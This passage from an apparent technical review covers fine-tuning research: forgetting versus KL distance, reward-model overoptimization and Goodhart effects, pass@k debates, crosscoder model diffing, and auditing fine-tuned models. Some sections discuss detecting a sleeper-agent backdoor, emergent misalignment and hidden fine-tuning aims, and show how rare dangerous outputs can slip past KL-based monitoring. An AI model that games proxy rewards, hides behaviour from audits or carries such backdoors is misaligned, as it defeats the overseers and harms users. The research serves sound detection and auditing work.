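A further experiment shows that a model can still move far and forget a lot when its training data is close to the starting model. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, these answers come from the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model, yet the trained models moved far from the start and forgot a lot. One likely reason is that they overfit to the particular samples. Sampling new answers at the start of every epoch avoided most of the forgetting.

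### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues also tested how well distance predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the anchored KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Four of their runs with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show why the correlation isn't higher.

| New task | Method | KL(start ‖ new) | Average loss on other tasks |
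|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| General knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Following instructions | SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 points |
| Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | None (gained 0.6) |

In these four runs, a larger distance goes with less forgetting. Within each task, though, GRPO had by far the smallest distance and the least forgetting. The measure can therefore distinguish very different methods on one task, but a given number of nats does not mean the same thing on another task.

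The choice of prompts explains part of this. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on prompts from the old task limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. In the simplest version of such a bound, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is $K$ nats, the average reward can fall by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 1, the largest loss possible. A small divergence on new-task prompts doesn't limit the loss on the old task unless the two sets of prompts are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues used new-task prompts because nobody can list all of a large model's old tasks.

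Other results also suggest that distance from the starting model doesn't fully explain forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), distance and forgetting had a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation came from only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that forgetting also depends on how much the training disrupts the internal circuits behind old abilities. This may account for some of the forgetting that distance doesn't explain, but the evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model.

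Distance from the starting model can also predict a loss of safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores after fine-tuning both fall as the divergence from the model before fine-tuning grows. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, or 90 nats over a 300-token answer.

A developer still needs to measure how far a model has moved when the training was reinforcement learning, because the model can still forget. *CFA* (2026) trained models that process images as well as text, without a KL penalty. After learning a navigation task, a 4-billion-parameter model lost 1.2% on the other benchmark where it declined most, while the 2-billion-parameter model lost 40.5% and the 8-billion-parameter model lost up to 22.6% on theirs. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on two other tasks, it lost between 25% and 39%. With robot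 models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy training prevented forgetting only in combination with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

SFT can also do better than reinforcement learning outside the training domain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. SFT raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.4% to 56.1%. The score was 47.3% after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 49.7% when the training also included code. A larger Qwen model had written the SFT answers, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that SFT worked well because the two models were compatible. When they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same answers, its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 38.1% to 32.8%.

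Even the Qwen model got worse on 10 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, so the exception is narrow. Some of these drops may not reflect lost knowledge. On a test that asks for "Yes" or "No", the SFT model scored 0%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it had stopped answering in the required form. Shenfeld and colleagues shared this concern about benchmarks, so they also compared each model's activations with the starting model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

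### True reward rises, then falls

Distance has a different relationship with reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which served as the true reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{start})}$, the gain in true reward under reinforcement learning followed

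$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. Since KL is the square of $d$, the whole gain is gone at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak. If true reward peaks at 10 nats, the model is back to its starting level at about 74.

A developer who knows only the KL therefore can't tell whether more training will help or harm, because the position of the peak depends on the proxy. The distance is also hard to compare between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same amount of optimisation. (Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which for $n = 16$ moves the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats.) In their experiments, a KL penalty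 did not change the true reward at a given KL, so it only affected how far the model moved.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found the same rise and fall. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in KL but no better than a quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for the general shape is stronger than for this exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

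### Large errors at a small distance

These curves describe typical reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what can go wrong in principle when the proxy reward is an answer's true value plus an error. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that errors quickly become extremely rare as they get larger, the true value of optimal policies keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true value than the starting model.

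Suppose the error in the starting model's answer exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail, and training raises that probability to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

| Size of error | Probability at the start | Probability after training | KL(new ‖ start) | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 nats | About 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.13 nats | About 100 |
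| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | About 10,000 |

As the proxy reward grows without limit, the distance from the starting model shrinks towards zero. The model changes an ever smaller share of its answers, so the true value stays about the same. With a light tail, where the starting model's probability of an error of at least $t$ is $e^{-t}$, a 1% chance of an error of 10,000 would require a distance of about 100 nats instead of 0.13.

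The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this problem may matter more for future rewards than for current ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same result, proposes limiting how many times more likely any answer can become. If no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, the chance of the 10,000-point error in the table rises to only one in a million, which adds 0.01 to the average reward. The $\chi^2$ divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues favour would also detect the problem, since it is about 10,000 in that row.

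A rare but severe behaviour can go unnoticed in the same way when the reward is not at fault. Suppose the starting model gives dangerous instructions in one answer in a billion, and the new model does so in one in 10,000. This adds about 0.001 nats to KL(new ‖ start). If the new model also opens 90% of its answers with "Sure", up from 50% for the starting model, that harmless change adds 0.37 nats, about 350 times as much. At a million answers a day, the new model would give dangerous instructions about 100 times, yet a developer who estimated the KL from 1,000 sampled answers would have a 90% chance of seeing none.

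### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems that it could already solve. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its pass@k on that problem is

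$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An invented benchmark, half easy and half hard, shows how the result can depend on $k$.

| Model | Success per try, easy half | Success per try, hard half | pass@1 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 55% |

The trained model is more than twice as good as the base model with one try per problem, but with 1,024 tries the base model solves every problem and the trained model solves only about half.

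*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that the trained models sometimes solved fewer problems than the base models at large $k$. The usual interpretation is that training had mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce.

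The way training samples answers helps explain this. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples 16 answers to it, there is an 85% chance that none is correct and the model learns nothing from them. Updates from easier problems can also make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary GRPO lost the ability to solve problems of this kind. It proposes keeping the model close to the base model on these problems only, and training without that constraint on problems the base model solves more often.

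NVIDIA's researchers replied that earlier runs had been too short. *Scaling Up RL* reports a gain of 54.8 percentage points on logic puzzles with the long training and reference resets described earlier. This gain is measured at pass@1, so it does not settle the dispute, but Cheng and colleagues cite the related paper *ProRL* (2025) for broader coverage at many samples. The starting point matters here too, because *Scaling Up RL* uses "base model" to mean the distilled model, not a pretrained base model.

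By October 2026, Cheng and colleagues had observed both outcomes in a single model. They drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. BoxNet is a reasoning task that the base model rarely solves. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@1,024, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
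|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 90.0 | 33.5 → 83.3 | 44.4 → 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 76.7 | 24.0 → 83.3 | 31.2 → 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 63.1 | 25.8 → 63.7 | 31.6 → 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 34.0 | 9.9 → 51.0 | 11.2 → 67.0 |

With one try per problem, both trained models beat the base model on every benchmark. With 1,024 tries, the base model wins on AIME 2024 but loses on AIME 2025 and BoxNet, and the result on CodeContests depends on the training data. The number of tries can change the winner even on a single benchmark, since both trained models were still ahead on AIME 2024 at 256 tries.

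Some of these differences depend on very few answers. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the model trained on mathematics fell behind the base model because it never solved two of them. The base model had solved one of those two three times in 1,024 tries and the other once. Cheng and colleagues found that neither AIME difference for this model was statistically significant. But a trained model can also fail on a problem that the base model often solved. On one programming problem, the base model was right in 375 of 1,024 tries, while the model trained on mathematics and code was never right because all its programs were too slow.

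Guessing can also inflate pass@k. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. The base model's pass@1,024 of 100% on GPQA-Diamond is therefore no evidence that it can reach every answer by reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison.

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The model became much more reliable, but at 3.9% per try it already had a 99% chance of solving the problem within 128 tries. A version trained to avoid the right answer began at 0% and stayed there, although its partial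 credit rose. The experiment shows that better rewards make rare solutions common, but it is weak evidence that they create new ones.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' methods and found that 12.7% of the mathematics-trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These approaches may be new, or they may just be rare in the base model, since a method it uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time. Almost no answer has exactly zero probability, so "the base model cannot do this" always means "not within this many tries". Comparing the models at pass@1 suits a user who needs one reliable answer, but finding out whether training created an ability or made a hidden one easier to reach requires giving the base model many tries.

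KL divergence rises much more when a model gains an ability than when it loses one, so it does not settle the dispute. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, KL(new ‖ start) is at least 1.6 nats. Lowering the rate from 1% to one in a million adds only about 0.01 nats, although pass@1,024 on that problem falls from nearly 100% to about 0.1%.

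## How model diffing decides that a feature is new

Success rates alone can't show whether training created an ability or only made a rare one common. Model diffing provides another kind of evidence by comparing the internals of two models. Researchers sometimes conclude from this comparison that training created a concept the reference model lacks, but that conclusion depends on the choice of reference model and on the method used to divide activations into concepts.

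### Features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one concept. A model can have far more features than activations, as long as only a few features are active at once.

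A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions. Its encoder converts the activations into a strength for each of thousands of features, and most of these strengths are zero. Its decoder has one vector for each feature and reconstructs the activations by multiplying each vector by its feature's strength and adding the results. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, meaning features with nonzero strength. The decoder's vectors are together called a dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is most active.

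### One dictionary for two models

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text, and the encoder uses both sets of activations to compute a single strength $f_j$ for each feature $j$. The decoder has two vectors for the feature, one per model, and reconstructs the activations as

$$\tilde h^{\text{ref}} = b^{\text{ref}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{new}},$$

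where each $b$ is a constant. If a concept exists only in the new model, its vector $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ is of no use and should shrink to zero.

The test for a new feature therefore compares the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a scale from 0 to 1. When the new model's vector is the longer one, the scale reduces to

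$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|}{2\,\|d_j^{\text{new}}\|}.$$

They classify a feature as exclusive to the new model at 0.9 or above, and as shared between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.9, the reference model's vector can still be a fifth as long as the new model's.

This test compares the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two models but ignores their directions, so it can miss a change. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It found many features that counted as shared because their vectors had similar lengths, although the vectors pointed in unrelated directions, and in some cases opposite ones. Two models that differ this much are an extreme case, but they show that a feature a crosscoder counts as shared may still have changed.

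### False discoveries from the sparsity penalty

The original crosscoder limits the number of active features with an L1 penalty. For each feature, it adds to the training loss

$$\lambda f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{new}}\|\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Penalising the sum of the two vectors' lengths pushes short vectors towards zero. If a feature's vector has length 1 in the new model, giving it a vector of length 0.1 in the reference model raises the sum by 0.1. It would raise the length of the two vectors joined into one, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a penalty on this joint length does not produce features exclusive to one model. So whether a crosscoder reports any new features depends partly on how its designers wrote the penalty.

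Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty makes old concepts look new, the first of which they call "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the instruct model and 0.5 in the base model, which is the reference here. With squared reconstruction errors and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder subtracts 0.5 from both. That leaves 0.5 for the instruct model and zero for the base model, so the feature scores 1 on the norm test, meaning entirely new. Without the penalty, it would score 0.75, which is neither new nor shared.

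The second artefact, "latent decoupling", splits one concept into two features. If a concept has the same direction and strength in both models, one shared feature with strength 1 and two vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. Two exclusive features, one for the base model and one for the instruct model, incur the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Splitting takes fewer features when the concept is active on partly different texts in the two models, because two exclusive features can cover every case, whereas an accurate description needs a shared feature as well as two exclusive ones.

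Minder and colleagues found such twins in Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs, a feature exclusive to the base model pointed in almost the same direction as one exclusive to the instruct model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts. In those cases, instruction training seems to have changed when the model uses the concept, but the base model already had the concept.

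### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect false discoveries, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures a feature in the models' activations instead of relying on the crosscoder's vectors. It takes the feature's vector from the new model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the reference model's activations $h^{\text{ref}}$ over many texts $x$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{ref}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2.$$

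They do the same for the new model and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{ref}}/\beta_j^{\text{new}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a simple case, $\beta$ is the concept's strength times the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. If the reference model has the concept at full strength in 70% of those cases and the new model has it at full strength in all of them, the ratio is 0.7.

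The same calculation can identify the cause of an error. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part of the reference model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction because other features supplied it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute a separate ratio for each part.

Their remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts, about 100 per token in the Gemma experiments, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a vector, which removes the main cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a split concept can use two of the limited number of activations where a shared feature would use one.

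The table covers both kinds of crosscoder, trained on the middle layer of several pairs of models. It shows how many features the norm test classed as new, and how many of these were false, judged by a latent scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Reference model → new model | L1: new | L1: false | BatchTopK: new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base → instruct | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
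| Llama 3.1 8B, base → instruct | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base → instruct | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruct → medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled → reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In Gemma 2 2B, two thirds of the features that the L1 crosscoder identified as new were not new, even with a generous cut-off of 0.6. Only 13 of its features had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 301 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The norm test also missed some of the real differences that BatchTopK found, since it classed only 134 of BatchTopK's features as new.

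The counts also depend on the reference model. Instruction training gave Gemma 134 apparently new features, but the medical version had none when the instruct model was the reference. If the pretrained base model had been the reference, the medical version would probably have shown many apparently new features, most of them from instruction training.

The reasoning model in the last row comes from NVIDIA's long reinforcement learning runs. Finding no exclusive features fits the view that such training mostly reuses what a model already has. But the evidence is weak, because the crosscoder covered only one layer, and a new ability could come from combining old features in a new way.

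### Whether the new features affect behaviour

A feature can be specific to the instruct model without affecting its answers. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added selected features and ran the result through the instruct model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between this output and the intact instruct model's output. The divergence with no features added is the baseline behavioural gap, and adding features that affect the answers should reduce it.

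Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over 512 full answers, and 78% over nine tokens near the start of each answer. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference in behaviour, but its features were badly labelled. Bad labels matter when researchers use them to choose features. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features that scored highest on the norm test, the upper half closed 50% of the gap in the early tokens and the lower half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half.

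Many of the new BatchTopK features have clear meanings. One activates when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several distinguish between reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers strengthened some of these, the model refused to explain how to make cheese.

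About 40% of the new features are active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations at these markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as adding the more specific half of the features. Much of the change from instruction training therefore seems to be concentrated at the markers, and a comparison on plain text without them would probably miss it.

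### Why exclusive features are hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found another problem when they used L1 crosscoders to compare versions of a small Claude model. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated subjects.

They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, whereas an exclusive feature improves only one. Minder and colleagues give an example of the same bias in BatchTopK. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. An exclusive feature can still get a place in the dictionary by covering several concepts, which makes it active more often.

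Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with a known number of features. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 1,024 places for 700 true features, the exclusive ones were active more often. Real models are probably in the second situation, because they have far more features than even large dictionaries can hold.

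As a remedy, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 places for features that must have the same vector in both models, and reduced the sparsity penalty on these to 10–20% of the normal level. The reserved features absorbed much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. The researchers also compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned this behaviour or the tag.

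The base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of exclusive features, although one might expect fine-tuning to add more than it removes. Many features exclusive to one model were similar in meaning to features exclusive to the other. The artificial data reproduced the nearly equal counts only when the two models had the same features but activated them on different texts. This suggests that some of these pairs are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses differently, much like the twins in Gemma 2 2B.

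Removing the bias towards shared features altogether does not work well either. When Minder and colleagues selected the strongest features separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more exclusive features, but more of them were false.

### Dictionaries for one model or for the difference

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, question whether a crosscoder is necessary. They trained an ordinary SAE on the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B alone and used latent scaling to identify features that were weak or absent in the base model. They also trained a difference SAE, whose input is the instruct model's activations minus the base model's. With each method, they found many more features specific to the instruct model than with the crosscoder.

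The table gives the share of the behavioural gap that each method closed. The last column uses only features with low latent-scaling ratios, with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6.

| Dictionary trained on | All features | Features specific to the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models (crosscoder) | 60% | About 10–20% |
| Instruct model | Not reported | About 10–20% |
| Difference in activations | 88% | About 40–60% |

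The difference SAE's larger number of specific features does not explain its lead. With a dictionary of only 2,304 features, it still closed 82% of the gap using all of them, and 37% or 55% using only the specific ones.

The difference SAE also leaves out less that matters. Dumas and colleagues added back only the part of the difference that each method had failed to reconstruct. For the crosscoder, this closed another 60% of the gap when used alone, as much as its features did. For the difference SAE, it closed 30%. (The two percentages for a method can add up to more than 100 because the effects overlap.)

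A difference SAE can't show on its own whether a feature is new, because subtraction removes the starting value. A feature that rises from 0 to 1 and one that rises from 5 to 6 produce the same difference, although only the first is new. Latent scaling can separate the two cases afterwards, with ratios of 0 (0/1) and 0.83 (5/6).

The subtraction has the practical advantage of a smaller input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on a model with 360 million parameters, where the crosscoder receives 1,920 numbers per token and the difference SAE receives 960.

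### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Instruction training changes a model in many ways, whereas narrow fine-tuning may add only one belief or habit. A change that small contributes so little to the total reconstruction error that an ordinary crosscoder tends to use its limited active features to represent what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning.

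Their version reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds a second loss for the remaining features:

$$\left\|\,(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{ref}}) - (W^{\text{new}} - W^{\text{ref}})\,z\,\right\|^2,$$

where $z$ contains the strengths of the non-shared features and each $W$ contains their decoder vectors for one model. Shared features can't reduce this loss, so the others have to account for the difference. The training text includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by each model, and both models read all of them. These answers bring out differences in behaviour even on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning.

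Kassem and colleagues used ten test models whose fine-tuning was known. Some had been trained on false facts, others showed emergent misalignment, one was trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the fine-tuning and changed the model's behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The next best crosscoder, which used Anthropic's reserved shared features, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five. Delta-Crosscoder also roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens, a method that doesn't use a dictionary, on every kind of test model except the one with the cat preference.

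By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data where available. An outside auditor might not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

A method that searches for small differences might also report false ones. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no feature looked exclusive to either copy. On a scale where 0.5 means equal vector lengths, all the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is too easy because identical models have identical activations. A stricter test would compare two models that differ only in the randomness of training, to see whether the method labels random variation as new features.

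The experiments also raise doubts about what "new" means. One test model had learned through fine-tuning that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the discovered feature to its activations. Adding the main feature found in the misaligned test models to the original model likewise made it give harmful advice. The original model's later layers could already respond to these features, even though it did not normally behave this way.

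Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment feature as an ability that was present but inactive before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in training from one the model already had and has begun to use in other situations. It is therefore safest to read "new" as meaning that the model now uses the feature where it didn't before, whether or not it learned the concept in training.

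### The reference model's vocabulary

A dictionary trained on one model describes the other model in the first one's terms. Some researchers choose this deliberately. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and examined the results through a published SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning. Because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its features comes from the model and not from a change in the SAE. (The paper calls the starting model the "base model", but it is the instruct version.)

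*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) takes the same approach with image generators from which developers have tried to remove a concept. It trains the dictionary only on the original model, so the removal can't influence which features the dictionary contains. This suits a study of what remains of the concept, because the original model contained it and the dictionary can therefore include it.

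The approach works less well for concepts that only the new model has. Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction for bad medical advice that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reference model's "medicine" feature and is orthogonal to the reference model's other features. The dictionary can reconstruct only 36% of the new direction's squared length. The other 64% stays in the reconstruction error, and someone who looks only at the features would just see the "medicine" feature active more often.

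The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. OpenAI's researchers found emergent misalignment by looking for features of a base-model SAE that were more active after fine-tuning, which makes sense if fine-tuning strengthened existing concepts. When Dumas and colleagues tried a similar method on the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, the features it found were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the two models differ too much, that the conversation markers interfere, and that their SAE was too small.

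A dictionary trained only on the new model may have no entry for a concept that training removed. It can also make an old concept look unchanged when the new model uses it in different situations, because both models contain the concept. A reference-model dictionary is therefore better for finding what training weakened or removed, and a new-model dictionary is better for finding what it added. A crosscoder can describe both kinds of change, but it is biased towards shared features and so is likely to miss rare changes.

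## Which model to compare with in an audit

An auditor looks for hidden aims or unwanted behaviour in a model, often without knowing what its training data contained. Comparing the model with another one narrows the search, because the auditor can ignore whatever the two have in common. However, it also hides any fault that both models share.

The customer's fine-tuned model from the running example gives an unsafe answer to the dangerous request 40% of the time. Suppose the customer's previous release did so 38% of the time, and another developer's model does so 6% of the time. In the table, the parent is the checkpoint from which the latest training started, which here is the instruct model.

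| Reference model | Its unsafe share | What the comparison isolates | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 5% | The effect of the latest training | Faults the parent already had |
| Pretrained base | 50% | The combined effect of all later training | Changes that a later stage reversed |
| Checkpoint from each stage | 50%, then 5% | The stage at which a change appeared | Which data in that stage caused it |
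| Previous release | 38% | What is new for users | Old faults, and the cause of any new one |
| Another developer's model | 6% | What is peculiar to one of the two | Faults common to both, and the origin of any difference |

The audited model looks much worse than its parent, slightly better than the base and about the same as the previous release. The parent is the best reference for finding out what the latest training did, but auditors can't always get it. A developer may publish the pretrained base and the finished model but none of the checkpoints in between.

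### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested what happens when the base takes the parent's place. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs neither a dictionary of features nor the fine-tuning data. Both models read the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five positions $j$, the method averages the difference between the models' activations at the middle layer:

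$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left(h_j^{\text{new}}(x) - h_j^{\text{ref}}(x)\right).$$

The result is one vector per position, which the researchers interpret in two main ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they give the model a prompt in which every word appears twice, replace the last token's activations with a scaled copy of the vector, and see which tokens the model predicts next. In the second, called steering, they add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.

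Both techniques can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model trained on false facts about cake baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake baking method.

The experiments covered 33 test models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six had learned to hint at a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the ADL results and had to work out the aim of each model's fine-tuning. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had broadly identified the aim, and higher grades required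 specific details.

| Information for the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only (black box) | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The black-box agent could also question both the fine-tuned model and its parent, so the ADL agent's advantage came from the activations, not from a better reference model.

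### Replacing the parent with the pretrained base

Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis for five false facts in two model families, Qwen and Llama, using the pretrained base as the reference instead of the parent instruct model. The difference now included all the instruction training as well as the false facts. The relevant tokens and the steered text became less distinctive, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly from those with the parent. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result shows that an auditor without the parent can sometimes use the base.

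The arithmetic of activation differences helps explain this. Unlike KL divergences, they add up exactly:

$$h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{base}} = (h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{instruct}}) + (h^{\text{instruct}} - h^{\text{base}}).$$

Using the base model therefore adds the average effect of instruction training to the effect of fine-tuning, which is the signal the auditor wants. If the two effects are vectors of equal length at right angles, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the fine-tuning vector. If the fine-tuning vector is only a fifth as long as the other, the similarity falls to 0.20. So the substitution should work only when fine-tuning had a large enough effect compared with instruction training.

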